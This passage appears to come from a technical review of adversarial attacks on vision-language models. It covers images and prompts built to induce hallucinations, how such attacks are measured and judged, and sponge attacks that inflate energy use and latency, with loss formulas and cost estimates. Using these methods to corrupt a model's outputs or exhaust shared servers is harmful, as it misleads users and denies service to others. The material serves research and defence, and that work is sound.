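| InstructBLIP | 56.33% | 7.34 | 5/255 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 60.00% | 7.67 | 8/255 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 40.66% | 6.66 | 8/255 |
| Shikra | 55.33% | 4.00 | 5/255 |

At 2/255, Shikra's accuracy rose by 1.33 points. All the accuracies in the paper are multiples of a third of a point, which is what a test of 100 questions would produce. If the test had 100 questions, the largest loss is equivalent to fewer than eight correct answers. A wrong answer also may not be a hallucination about the image, because the model may correctly identify what the image shows but lack the knowledge needed to answer. Wang and colleagues didn't test random noise on these questions.

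### Is the effect larger than that of random noise?

For captions, Wang and colleagues compared noise at each budget with the attack's best result at any budget, which favours the attack. At equal budgets, noise did better in three cases. On MiniGPT-4 at 2/255, noise added 5.22 points and the attack added 3.29. In the other two, MiniGPT-4 at 5/255 and Shikra at 2/255, noise was ahead by less than a tenth of a point.

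The attack probably does more than disturb the image, although the MiniGPT-4 result alone might suggest otherwise. Four models, three budgets and three decoding rules give 36 comparisons. The attack raised the share of hallucinated sentences in all 36, while noise raised it in only 15. The attack had a larger effect than noise in 33, including all 12 at a budget of 8/255. These comparisons aren't independent, because many of them share the same unaltered baseline, but chance would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern.

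Individual results are still unreliable. Noise lowered the score by as much as 5.04 points, and there is no obvious reason it would make a model so much more truthful.

Averages over the four models are more reliable. With beam search at 8/255, the attack raised the share of hallucinated sentences by 4.79 points on average, while noise lowered it by 1.22. The attack's real effect at this budget is probably around five or six points. At 2/255, the attack raised the share by 2.26 points and noise raised it by 0.88, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion. Because the increase across many images is modest, an attacker can have little confidence that the attack will cause a false description of any particular image.

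### Are attention sinks responsible?

The noise control tests whether the perturbation needs to be optimised, but not whether it needs to create sinks. A better test of the mechanism would use another gradient-based attack that has the same budget but ignores attention, such as one that pushes the image encoder's vectors away from their original values. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. They chose the weight α after an ablation study, which compares versions of a method with parts changed or removed, but they don't report its results, so the separate effects of the two losses are unknown.

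Their main example suggests that sinks are at most part of the explanation. While the attack runs, LLaVA-1.5 describes a photograph of a man eating cereal. The sink moves from the word "items" at step 1 to "hand" at step 10 and to a punctuation mark at step 18, which fits the theory. By step 18, the description calls the man a woman. But the word "woman" appears near the start of the first sentence, before any punctuation, and a language model can attend only to earlier tokens, so the sink at the punctuation mark cannot have caused the error.

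A changed representation of the image could have caused the hallucination. The gradients of both losses pass through the image encoder, so a perturbation built to redirect attention also alters the visual information that the language model receives. Zini and colleagues showed that disrupting the encoder alone can change a model's description. *SHIELD* (2025) likewise traces some ordinary hallucination to the encoder, including its vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. Two of Wang and colleagues' own observations also support this explanation. The attack transfers better between models with the same type of encoder, and it still increased hallucination when they cut answers off before the first sink.

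Later work supports a link between sinks and hallucination. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) reports a strong association between severe sink patterns and hallucination in LLaVA-1.5. It examined the model's attention heads, the parallel units that each calculate their own attention weights. In heads dominated by sinks, the ten tokens with the most attention all came from meaningless background regions, and the token that showed the relevant detail received only a tenth as much attention as these sinks. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) used sinks to detect hallucination in text-only models. Sinks could predict hallucination without causing it, however, and *KVSmooth*, which appeared a year after the attack, still describes why sinks trigger hallucination as unexplained.

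Some sinks may be useful. In *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues link most hallucinations to sink patterns among image tokens, yet their remedy strengthens such sinks in the model's early layers. These sinks differ from the text sinks that Wang and colleagues induce, but the result suggests that more sinks do not always mean more hallucination. The layer and the type of token seem to matter.

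### Replications and later attacks

No one seems to have independently replicated the attack as of October 2026. Wang and colleagues release their code only on request and for research, to limit misuse, which may have slowed attempts. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists using adversarial images to create additional sinks as a way to trigger hallucination, but does not test it.

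*Attention Hijacking* (2026), a later attack that also manipulates attention, alters an image so that a model gives the same chosen reply, such as a refusal, to many different questions. During optimisation, it strengthens the attention link between the image and the chosen reply and weakens the influence of the text. This makes the image more influential, whereas Wang and colleagues try to make the model neglect it. Both attacks can produce a false answer, because an image that contains the attacker's perturbation is no longer reliable evidence.

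VMA, the steering attack by Wang and colleagues (a different team), and TokRA had far higher success rates, but on narrower tests, with questions about one object at a time. *Mirage in the Eyes* measured false statements in open descriptions, so its gain of a few points cannot be compared directly with those rates. TokRA's results on the much newer Qwen3-VL do show that an attacker can insert a false object without trying to induce attention sinks.

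## What other inputs induce hallucination, and why do reported success rates differ so much?

Attackers can make a model hallucinate without inducing attention sinks. They can hide an object, build a scene that contradicts the model's learned associations, write text into the picture, or ask about something that isn't there. Most of these methods don't require the model's weights, and some leave the image unaltered. The reported effects range from a few percentage points to nearly 100%, largely because the papers use different measures of success.

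### Hiding an object

People may alter a photograph so that a vision-language model won't mention a part they want to keep private. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche et al., 2025) proposed an attack that hides a chosen region while keeping the rest of the scene intelligible to the model. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2026) found that after such an attack, the model often invents something in place of the hidden object.

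The VIP paper attributes these hallucinations to missing information. VIP suppresses the region's influence in the early layers of the image encoder, so the language model lacks usable information about that part of the picture and guesses from the rest of the scene and its training. In one example, VIP hid a person in a scene with pigeons and a park bench, and InstructBLIP then described an abstract painting and mentioned a fire hydrant. Cruder methods can have the same effect. When Guesmi and Shafique blurred or masked chickens beside a fence, the model reported dogs or cows.

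Their alternative, Background-Consistent Re-encoding (BCR), makes the object's visual tokens resemble background instead of suppressing them. The attacker needs white-box access and marks the object with a box. BCR then adjusts the pixels to lower three main losses, summed over four late layers of the encoder:

L_stat = ‖μ(Z_r) − μ(Z_b)‖² + ‖σ(Z_r) − σ(Z_b)‖²

L_dict = average of ‖zᵢ − ẑᵢ‖² over the tokens i inside the box

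L_pres = average of ‖zⱼ(x′) − zⱼ(x)‖² over the background tokens j

Z_r and Z_b are the vectors inside and outside the box. L_stat matches their means μ and standard deviations σ. L_dict moves each token zᵢ in the box towards ẑᵢ, a weighted average of background vectors that gives the most weight to those most similar to zᵢ. L_pres keeps the background tokens close to their original values. A small fourth term keeps the perturbation smooth.

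Guesmi and Shafique tested BCR on LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, using 1,000 photographs from the large labelled collection ImageNet and further images from MS-COCO. They counted an object as hidden if the original caption mentioned it and the new one didn't. Their hallucination rate is the share of objects in the new caption that are missing from the original caption and that GLIP, a separate object detector, can't find in the altered image. The ranges below cover the three models.

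| Method | Object hidden | Hallucination rate, ImageNet | Hallucination rate, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 100% | 45–59% | 59–63% |
| VIP | 80–98% | 41–48% | 52–58% |
| BCR | 89–98% | 14–19% | 18–23% |

BCR seems to cause much less hallucination than VIP, but the rates may not measure quite what Guesmi and Shafique intended. They also report the share of originally mentioned objects that remain in the new caption. This share and the hallucination rate add up to exactly 100% in 23 of the 24 results for attacked images, although the definitions don't require it. For example, if a caption with five objects loses only the hidden object and gains none, 80% of the objects remain and the hallucination rate is zero. One column may be 100% minus the other, in which case the hallucination rate includes objects that the model stopped mentioning.

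The evidence for gap-filling is also indirect. VIP changed the images far more visibly than BCR did. Its images scored 0.65 to 0.80 on SSIM, a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while BCR's scored 0.94 to 0.96. VIP may therefore have caused more hallucination because it damaged the whole picture more. A fairer test would be to add BCR's background loss to VIP and check whether the gap alone still causes hallucination.

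BCR doesn't eliminate hallucination either, despite the term "hallucination-free" in the paper's full title. In one underwater scene, it made InstructBLIP replace the hidden object with a sea urchin that wasn't there, which Guesmi and Shafique call a plausible substitution. They also acknowledge that repeated yes/no questions about the region may reveal the hidden object. Their perturbation budget was ε = 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 51/255, over six times the common budget of 8/255.

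### Scenes that contradict expectations

An attacker can also exploit a model's expectations by editing the image. *AutoHallusion* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) automates this. It first asks the model, in text, which objects it associates with a scene. It then pastes in an object that doesn't belong, such as a cooking pot in an office, or one half of a familiar pair, such as a coffee maker without coffee beans, or it removes an object that the scene would normally contain. Finally, it asks whether particular objects are present and where they are. A model that relies too much on its expectations may say there is no pot or report coffee beans that aren't there.

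These edits are plainly visible and have no perturbation budget. Wu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4V-Turbo and Claude 3, and report success rates of 97.7% on generated scenes and 98.7% on real photographs. Yet on a benchmark they built from the same experiments, GPT-4V-Turbo answered 66% of the questions correctly. Both results can hold because each image comes with several questions, and the attack counts as successful if any answer is wrong or inconsistent. If each answer had an independent 34% chance of being wrong, at least one of ten answers would be wrong about 98% of the time.

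A control experiment on GPT-4V-Turbo gives better evidence that expectations matter. Wu and colleagues compared objects that clashed with the scene to objects that fitted it. The overall success rate was similar, at 96% for clashing objects and 93% for fitting ones, but the rate of wrong answers about whether the object was present was 62% for clashing objects and 27.5% for fitting ones. This rate fell from 78.5% to 43.5% as a clashing object grew from 100 to 400 pixels across. Wu and colleagues attribute the size effect to the image encoder, which handles small objects poorly, so not every error comes from language expectations.

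### Misleading text in images

Vision-language models can read words in a picture, so a false label may lead a model to name the wrong object. The model may also notice that the label conflicts with the rest of the image. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which a model recognised both the text and the image behind it, and questioned the input.

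Text that contains no false claim can still disrupt some models, and the same text can help others. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) tested the effect of placing the prompt for a POPE question inside the picture. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 84% to 55% and InstructBLIP's from 74.4% to 54%, because both models answered "yes" 99% of the time and so confirmed almost every absent object. But Qwen2.5-VL improved from 80.2% to 84.3% and found some small or partly hidden objects it had missed before. The experiment doesn't measure how well a false label works, because the added text was an instruction.

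### Questions about absent objects

A question can induce hallucination by presupposing an object that isn't in the image. Suppose a user shows a model the park photograph from the beginning, which has no people in it, and asks what the man on the bench is reading. A model that accepts the premise has to invent the man and what he is reading.

*Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced HALLUCINOGEN, a benchmark of 90,000 image-prompt pairs that tests models with indirect questions about objects that may be absent. Most of the eleven models tested performed close to random guessing on most prompt types. Asking the models to reason step by step increased hallucination, perhaps because a model that accepts a false premise then builds on it.

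### Attacks and benchmarks

HALLUCINOGEN calls its prompts "hallucination attacks", although it alters no images. A hallucination attack, as defined here, adds errors that the model wouldn't make on the original input, while a benchmark exposes errors that the model already makes. The two are easy to separate when a perturbation is small, because the picture still shows the same objects and the correct answer stays the same. Any consistent increase in errors then comes from the perturbation. AutoHallusion is harder to classify because its edits change the scene and often the correct answer too.

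POPE's "adversarial" setting is a benchmark rather than an attack, because it only asks about likelier absent objects and doesn't alter the image. Even a milder change in the questions can almost double the error rate. *SAVAA* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5-8B, a recent open model, answered 90.96% of POPE questions correctly when the absent objects were random but 82.85% when they were common ones. The model confirmed present objects equally often in both settings, so nearly all the extra errors were false claims that an absent object was there.

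### Why one paper reports 99% and another six points

VMA made models deny a present object at least 98.97% of the time. The attention-sink attack in *Mirage in the Eyes* raised the share of hallucinated sentences by at most about six percentage points in its main white-box tests, which used beam search and no added defences. Wang and colleagues tested VMA with one yes/no question about one object in each image, and the attack optimised the answer to that question. *Mirage in the Eyes* scored every sentence of an open description, and more than half of those sentences were false without an attack.

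A single attack on a single model could produce both figures. For example, a model asked whether there is a dog in each of 100 photographs of dogs might wrongly answer "no" for 3 of the original photographs and 99 of the altered ones.

The same model then describes each photograph in five sentences, one of which is about the dog. For the original photographs, 300 of the 500 sentences (60%) contain a hallucination. Suppose the perturbation makes the model call the dog a cat in 75 descriptions. If 60% of those 75 dog sentences already contained another false detail, 45 were false before the perturbation and only 30 are newly false, so the total rises to 330 (66%).

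| Measure | Original photographs | Altered photographs | Likely headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" to the question about the dog | 3% | 99% | 99% success |
| Sentences with a hallucination | 60% | 66% | A rise of six points |

Even if the attack made the dog sentence false in every description, the second measure would rise by only eight points. A third measure could count the descriptions that contain at least one false sentence. If errors were independent, about 99% of the original descriptions would already meet that criterion, so a paper using this measure could report a 99% success rate even if its attack had no effect.

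The high starting rate in *Mirage in the Eyes* explains only a small part of the gap. LLaVA-1.5 began at 59.62%, so the attack could have added up to 40.38 points, but it added 5.45, about 13% of the possible increase. VMA achieved nearly all of its possible increase. Most of the difference must come from the task and from how directly each attack optimised the measured result.

The hallucination rate without an attack also depends on the decoding method, the rule a model uses to choose its words. For InstructBLIP, the share of hallucinated sentences was 49.39% under nucleus sampling, 62.91% under beam search and 68.05% under greedy decoding. That spread is almost three times the attack's largest effect in the main white-box tests, so researchers can't compare attacks tested with different decoding methods.

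The main tests also miss different kinds of error:

| Test | What it scores | What it misses | Errors on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIRᵢ | Objects mentioned in a caption | Objects outside its 80 classes | 10.5–18.8% for LLaVA |
| POPE | Yes/no answers about present and absent objects | Objects the model would mention unprompted | 7–17% for three models in *SAVAA* |
| VMA's test | One answer about a present object | Invented objects | 0.34–6.69% |
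| *Mirage in the Eyes* | Sentences in a description | Objects the model leaves out | 53–63% |
| Guesmi and Shafique | Objects new to the caption | Errors already in the original caption | 0% by definition |
| *AutoHallusion* | Several answers about one image | How many of the answers were wrong | Not given |

A better score on one of these tests needn't mean fewer hallucinations elsewhere. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts higher POPE accuracy as less hallucination, including for models fine-tuned on about 160,000 yes/no pairs patterned on POPE. This fine-tuning could improve a model's answers to POPE questions without making its descriptions more accurate.

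### How reliable are the judges?

A program can score a yes/no answer by matching the word, but an open description needs a judge. *Mirage in the Eyes* uses GPT-4 as the judge and tells it to watch for objects missing from the human annotations, which probably explains why GPT-4 sometimes marks a true statement as false.

If this bias were constant, it would cancel out when researchers subtract the rate on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues give enough data to check this for two models. For MiniGPT-4, GPT-4's rate exceeded the human experts' rate by 5.1 points on unaltered images and 5.3 points on altered ones, so the bias almost cancels out. For LLaVA-1.5, the gap grew from 2.7 to 5.5 points, so GPT-4 measured a larger rise than the experts did.

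Wang and colleagues compared only average rates, so GPT-4 and the experts could have reached similar totals while marking different sentences. The published figures also average the two experts' labels, which hides how often they disagreed.

*AutoHallusion* has a different problem, because GPT-4V-Turbo judged every model's answers, including its own, and also ranked as the most robust. Wu and colleagues inspected the cases their system had counted as successful and found that it had evaluated 92.6% of the questions and answers correctly. This check can find false alarms but not hallucinations that the judge missed. An error rate of 7.4% matters little when the success rate is close to 98%, but it could easily create or hide a six-point rise unless the judge makes the same mistakes on altered and unaltered images.

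A detector such as GLIP avoids the biases of a language model, but it can still be wrong. Guesmi and Shafique ran GLIP on the altered images, where the perturbation might mislead it too. Running it on the original images would be safer, since the perturbation isn't meant to change what a person sees.

### What a comparable test would report

To compare two attacks fairly, researchers would run both on the same models and images, with the same perturbation budget and decoding rule. They would also test unaltered images and random noise. They would ask about both present and absent objects, because a model that answers "no" to everything after an attack gets only the questions about present objects wrong. They would then ask for an open description in a new conversation, to see whether the false answer appears there too. Some benchmarks already combine yes/no questions with open descriptions.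 According to *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025), AMBER includes both generative and discriminative tasks, annotates four types of hallucination and does not need a language model as a judge.

Studies should report both new errors and corrections, because a net increase of 30 false answers could mean 30 new errors, or 100 new errors and 70 corrections. The second pattern would suggest that the perturbation mostly makes the model less stable. Descriptions are harder to compare this way because their sentences rarely correspond one to one, but researchers could compare the objects mentioned in each description.

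A single success rate also gives the same weight to a misidentified main object and an extra cup on a table. The human experts in *Mirage in the Eyes* distinguished five types of error, including wrong main objects, wrong numbers and fabricated details. Human raters who don't know which images an attacker has altered could label a sample of the answers by type, and the paper could then report how often the automatic judge agrees with them on individual sentences.

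## What does a sponge example cost, and where does the cost arise?

A sponge example can make each step of a model's computation use more energy, or make the model take more steps. Increasing the energy per step raised the energy use of image classifiers by only 1% to 3%, whereas adding steps has multiplied the energy use of some text-generating models by more than 40.

### Fewer zeros to skip

A neural network can use very different amounts of energy to process two inputs of the same size. In *Sponge Examples*, a 2020 preprint that appeared at a security conference in 2021, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues searched for the inputs that require the most energy.

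One reason for the difference is activation sparsity, which is how many of the network's activations (the numbers its units pass on) are zero. Many image networks use a function called ReLU that turns every negative activation into zero. Because multiplying by zero gives zero, some specialised chips skip these multiplications, and they also compress the zeros when they move data to and from memory. An input that produces fewer zeros therefore makes these chips do more multiplications and move more data.

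With white-box access, Shumailov and colleagues looked for images that minimise

− Σ ‖aₗ‖₂, summed over the layers l

where aₗ holds all the activations of layer l. This is a proxy loss, because it rewards large activations and only indirectly reduces the number of zeros. The images needed valid pixel values but had no perturbation budget, so they didn't have to resemble a photograph. A second method, a genetic algorithm, needs no gradients. It mixes and mutates a pool of images and keeps the ones that cost the most.

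The differences on an ordinary graphics processor were too small to measure reliably, so Shumailov and colleagues estimated energy use with a simulated chip that saves energy by skipping zeros. Across seven image classifiers, sponge examples used 1% to 3% more energy than ordinary photographs. ResNet-18, a small classifier, used 51.7 millijoules on a photograph and 53.4 on a sponge example. Skipping zeros saved about 12.9% of the chip's energy on the photographs and 10.1% on sponge examples, so most of the saving remained under attack.

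Attackers can get a similar effect without any optimisation by using an image of nearly uniform colour. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, noticed that the sponge images from both methods had large patches of nearly uniform colour. The early layers of these classifiers apply filters that respond to patterns such as edges. A flat image contains few patterns, so the responses cluster tightly around zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts them, more often upwards than downwards in the networks the paper examined. Even a small upward shift can make the whole cluster positive, and ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. A detailed image produces a wider spread of responses, so many stay negative and ReLU sets them to zero.

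On ResNet-18, 59% of the activations after ReLU were non-zero for ordinary photographs, 67% for sponge examples made with either of the original methods, and 71% for almost uniform images. The uniform images took practically no time to make, while each optimised image took 23 to 136 minutes, depending on the method and model. Picking the photographs with the most non-zero activations from a large collection worked about as well on some of the models. Müller and Quiring measured the share of non-zero activations but not energy. In Shumailov and colleagues' simulation, an increase from 60% to 69% on the same network used only about 3% more energy, so the extra energy for a uniform image is probably also small.

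This mechanism matters less for vision-language models. Most of their image encoders replace ReLU with smoother functions that rarely produce exact zeros, and ordinary graphics processors gain little from scattered zeros anyway. It matters more on hardware designed around sparse activity. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) studies sponge attacks on spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through occasional pulses, and estimates the attacks' effect on energy use on Loihi-1, a chip for such networks. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, describe a different threat, in which an attacker interferes with a model's training so that every later input takes more energy and time to process.

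### More steps

Shumailov and colleagues found much larger effects on language models. A translation model runs more times when the input leads to a longer translation. Unusual spelling also splits the input into more tokens. In their example, a 16-letter word takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one typo.

In one English-to-German test with 15-character inputs, sponge examples raised energy use on a graphics processor from 28 to 875 joules, a factor of about 31. Random characters raised it by only 36%. The factor for sponge examples was almost the same on the simulated chip, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on one kind of hardware.

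Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service without access to its model. Inputs of 50 characters raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. This 6,000-fold increase compares the worst sponge example with the average ordinary sentence. The researchers suspected that the service stored earlier results, which may have made the baseline unusually fast if it did so for ordinary sentences. The local experiments are therefore a better guide to the extra computation.

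NICGSlowDown applied the same idea to models that take an image and write text. Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *NICGSlowDown*, attacked four image captioners that were much smaller than today's vision-language models. Their attack lowers the sum L_eos + λ · L_dep, where

L_eos = average over i of [ lᵢ(eos) − Σₖ pᵢ(k) · lᵢ(k) ]

L_dep = average over i of [ lᵢ(oᵢ) − Σₖ pᵢ(k) · lᵢ(k) ]

Here lᵢ(k) is the model's raw score for token k at position i, pᵢ(k) is its probability, and oᵢ is the token the model currently picks. The first loss lowers the score of the end-of-sequence token compared with the average score. The second does the same to the words of the current caption. Chen and colleagues added it because each word depends on the previous one. If the caption still reads "a dog catches a frisbee", those words make the model likely to stop there, and lowering the end-of-sequence score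 alone may not prevent it. The weight λ balances the two losses.

The attack increased the number of decoding steps by up to 484%, to almost six times the original number. Response time rose by up to 199% on a CPU and 290% on a GPU. It makes sense that time rose less than steps, because the captioner encodes the image only once, however long the caption is. The abstract gives 484% as the increase in latency, but the introduction gives it as the increase in steps.

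### Energy per token

Verbose images extended this approach to larger models. Because Gao and colleagues found that energy rises roughly linearly with length, their results give an approximate cost per token. MiniGPT-4 used 329.5 joules for an average answer of 45.29 tokens on unaltered MS-COCO images, and 2,113.3 joules for an average of 321.35 tokens on verbose images:

329.5 / 45.29 ≈ 7.3 joules per token

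2,113.3 / 321.35 ≈ 6.6 joules per token

Both results are about 7 joules per token, so the model used more energy because it wrote more tokens. A fixed amount of energy per request would produce the slight fall in energy per token. A straight line through the two averages gives about 6.5 joules for each extra token and 37 joules of fixed energy, which covers work such as encoding the image. Two points aren't enough to estimate the fixed energy precisely, but it is clearly a small part of the total.

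The same calculation helps explain how the older attacks work on vision-language models. Gao and colleagues also tested the activation attack from *Sponge Examples* and NICGSlowDown, with the same perturbation budget and number of steps as for verbose images. Dividing energy by length gives these values, in joules per token:

| Model | Unaltered images | Activation attack | NICGSlowDown | Verbose images |
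|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.95 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| BLIP-2 | 1.82 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.42 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.38 | 2.26 | 2.14 | 2.25 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 7.28 | 6.31 | 6.35 | 6.58 |

The activation attack increased total energy use on every model, from 330 to 1,391 joules on MiniGPT-4, almost entirely because the answers became longer. The energy per token suggests that the attack didn't make each step use much more energy. It was lower than for unaltered images on three of the four models. On BLIP it was higher, but the two attacks that don't target activation size raised it further.

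The absolute values depend heavily on the setup. MiniGPT-4 used three times as much energy per token as InstructBLIP, even though both used the seven-billion-parameter language model Vicuna and ran on the same type of processor. The difference probably comes from software or settings.

Gao and colleagues also measured one request at a time, which uses a processor inefficiently. BLIP-2 drew about 40 watts on average while responding to a verbose image, whereas crafting that image on the same model drew about 152 watts. A busy server handles many requests together and reads the model's weights from memory once for all of them. It should therefore use less energy per token, and one verbose image should add less to its energy use.

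### Image tokens, memory and experts

Before a vision-language model writes its first token, it processes all the image and question tokens in a pass called prefill, which takes longer when there are more image tokens. Shumailov and colleagues didn't pursue larger images because most image networks of the time resized every picture to a fixed size. Some newer models keep more of the original resolution. If one token covers 32 by 32 pixels, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 1,024 tokens, and doubling its width and height raises the number to 4,096. A perturbation normally can't increase the number of image tokens, because it changes the image's pixel values but not its size.

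Each token also takes up memory. The model stores two sets of vectors for it, called keys and values, so that later tokens can attend to it without repeating the computation. This store is the key-value cache, and its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs about 0.15 megabytes of memory per token, or 1.5 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens. The server can't free this memory until the answer ends.

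The model also reads the cache at every step, so later tokens take slightly longer than earlier ones. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, a different team from those behind VMA and *Mirage in the Eyes*, approximate the time for one step as

T ≈ a · F / W + b

where F is the number of tokens in the caches of all running requests, a is the cache size per token, W is the speed at which the processor reads memory, and b covers the work that doesn't depend on the cache. For a single request, this makes total time grow somewhat faster than length. The effect is small at first. If the example model has eight billion parameters, its weights take about 16 gigabytes, so even a 10,000-token cache adds only about a tenth to the data read at each step. This is consistent with the nearly straight lines that Gao and colleagues found for answers of a few hundred tokens.

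Sponge examples could also cause delays in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, which may sit on different processors. The number of experts per token is usually fixed, so an attacker can't easily increase the computation for one token. But an input that sends many tokens to the same expert could overload one processor while the others wait. It is unclear how large this effect would be on a busy server, where other users' tokens would even out the load. Related attacks target networks that skip parts of their computation on easy inputs. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, includes these networks among the targets of white-box sponge attacks, which it describes as tailored to particular architectures or environments.

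### Does one slow request delay other users?

On a modern server, one slow request barely delays others unless the server runs out of cache memory. Older servers processed requests in fixed batches and couldn't start the next batch until the longest answer had finished. With continuous batching, the server checks for finished answers after every token and gives any free place in the batch to a waiting request. A verbose image therefore occupies one place for a long time while short requests pass through the others.

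Wang and colleagues measured how much an attack slows down other users of the same server. They ran Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, on a server that handled up to 16 requests at once, and used LoopLLM, a text attack that makes answers very long. Even when 50% to 75% of the requests were attacks, other users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. The time between later tokens rose by about 7%, because all requests share the same memory bandwidth.

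They also derived a limit on the average extra wait that one hostile request causes:

extra wait ≤ prefill time of the hostile request / B

where B is the number of places. The length of the hostile answer doesn't appear in the formula. The limit applies only while the server has spare capacity and free cache memory.

Once the cache is full, the server must hold back new requests or interrupt running ones, which then take extra work to resume. Wang and colleagues designed the Fill and Squeeze attack to keep a server in this state. They compared it with LoopLLM and two other text attacks, Engorgio and ExtendAttack. The table shows the average time, in seconds, that ordinary users waited for their first token. The range for Fill and Squeeze covers its two versions.

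| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05–35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83–104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31–16.08 |

Earlier attacks had mixed results in tests by Wang and colleagues, who nonetheless call them "largely ineffective" against modern servers. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack raised the average wait to more than 160 times normal and did better than one version of Fill and Squeeze. Engorgio caused almost no delay and never made the server interrupt a request, whereas LoopLLM and ExtendAttack caused interruptions on every model. Long answers can therefore delay other users if enough of them run at the same time to fill the cache.

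Averages can also hide how unevenly delays are spread across requests. Under LoopLLM, the DeepSeek model's average wait was 1.07 seconds, but 99% of ordinary requests waited no more than 0.56 seconds, so a few requests must have waited far longer.

These results come from one server program with its default settings and no limit on how much cache memory each customer could use. Splitting the model across four processors instead of two greatly reduced the delay, and with eight, an attack of the same strength was ineffective. The requests contained only text, but a vision-language model keeps its image tokens in the same kind of cache, so large images should fill it sooner.

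### How many uses repay the attacker?

Crafting a verbose image takes far more energy than answering it once. Gao and colleagues measured both costs on BLIP-2. With 1,000 optimisation steps, crafting one image used 67,231 joules and took 442 seconds. The model then used 321.59 joules to answer it, compared with 17.91 for an unaltered image, so the number of uses needed to match the attacker's energy is

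67,231 / (321.59 − 17.91) ≈ 222

The attacker can stop earlier and break even sooner:

| Optimisation steps | Energy to craft the image | Extra energy per use | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,594 J | 119 J | 56 |
| 500 | 36,537 J | 268 J | 137 |
| 1,000 | 67,231 J | 304 J | 222 |

The last 500 steps use almost as much energy as the first 500 but add only 36 joules per use, so they take over 850 uses to break even. Measured in processor time, the full 1,000 steps break even after 59 uses, because each verbose image takes 7.5 seconds longer to process than an unaltered one.

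All these figures hold only if every use triggers the full computation. A server might instead reuse its stored answer for a repeated image, and Müller and Quiring note that repeated inputs are easy to detect. The calculation also depends on the image working on the victim's model as well as on the one used to craft it.

A sponge example probably costs the operator more in processor time than in electricity. The average verbose image took MiniGPT-4 an extra 57 seconds and 1,784 joules to process. If a processor rents for $2 an hour and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra time would cost about 3 cents and the extra electricity less than a hundredth of a cent. The cost per image would be much lower on a server that shares the processor among many requests.

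If the service charges a flat fee or a price per request, the operator bears the cost of a longer answer, but if it charges per token, whoever sends the image pays for most of it. At $1.50 per million output tokens, the price that Wang and colleagues assume, the 276 extra tokens from MiniGPT-4 would cost about 0.04 cents. That is more than the cost of the electricity in this example but much less than the cost of the processor time. Attacks that delay other users can do more damage for the same money. At the prices assumed above, each test of Fill and Squeeze cost less than a dollar.

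An attacker who can write the prompt may not need a crafted image. One version of Fill and Squeeze used ordinary text requests for long answers and raised the average wait on Qwen3-8B from 0.15 to 11 seconds. A verbose image is more useful when the attacker controls the picture but not the question, for example when a website automatically captions every photograph its users upload.

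## How can an image keep a model from ending its answer?

An altered image can keep a model writing by making the end-of-sequence token less probable at each step and by changing the earlier words so that the answer doesn't reach its usual end. Verbose images, which Gao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, do both. Later papers use them as a baseline. The original tests used four models from 2022 and 2023, which are now old.

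### How small a change is enough

Suppose a model ends its answer with the same probability p at every step. The average answer is then 1/p tokens long. BLIP's answers typically average 10 tokens, which corresponds to p = 10%. An attacker can make the average answer 32 times longer, or 320 tokens, by lowering p from 10% to about 0.3%, without ruling out the end-of-sequence token completely.

The length limit changes this calculation slightly. If the model must stop after M tokens, the average length is

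(1 − (1 − p)ᴹ) / p

With M = 512, the limit that Gao and colleagues used, an average of 319 tokens requires p to be about 0.2%. About 36% of the answers would then reach the limit, and without the limit the average would be about 500 tokens.

In real models, the end-of-sequence token is very unlikely in the middle of a phrase and very likely once a caption is complete. The lengths of BLIP's captions for unaltered photographs have a standard deviation of only about 2 tokens, whereas a constant 10% chance of stopping at each token would produce one of about 9.5. The attacker therefore mainly has to get the model past the few places where it would normally stop.

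The decoding rule can help an image keep the model from ending its answer. In the main experiments, the models used nucleus sampling, which picks only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If the end-of-sequence token falls outside this group, the model can't pick it, even if its probability is still a few per cent.

### The three losses

Let N be the number of tokens in the model's current answer, and let fᵢ be the model's probabilities for the token at position i. The first loss is the average probability of stopping:

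L₁ = (1/N) · Σ fᵢ(eos)

The average covers every position because the attacker can't know where a randomly sampled answer will end.

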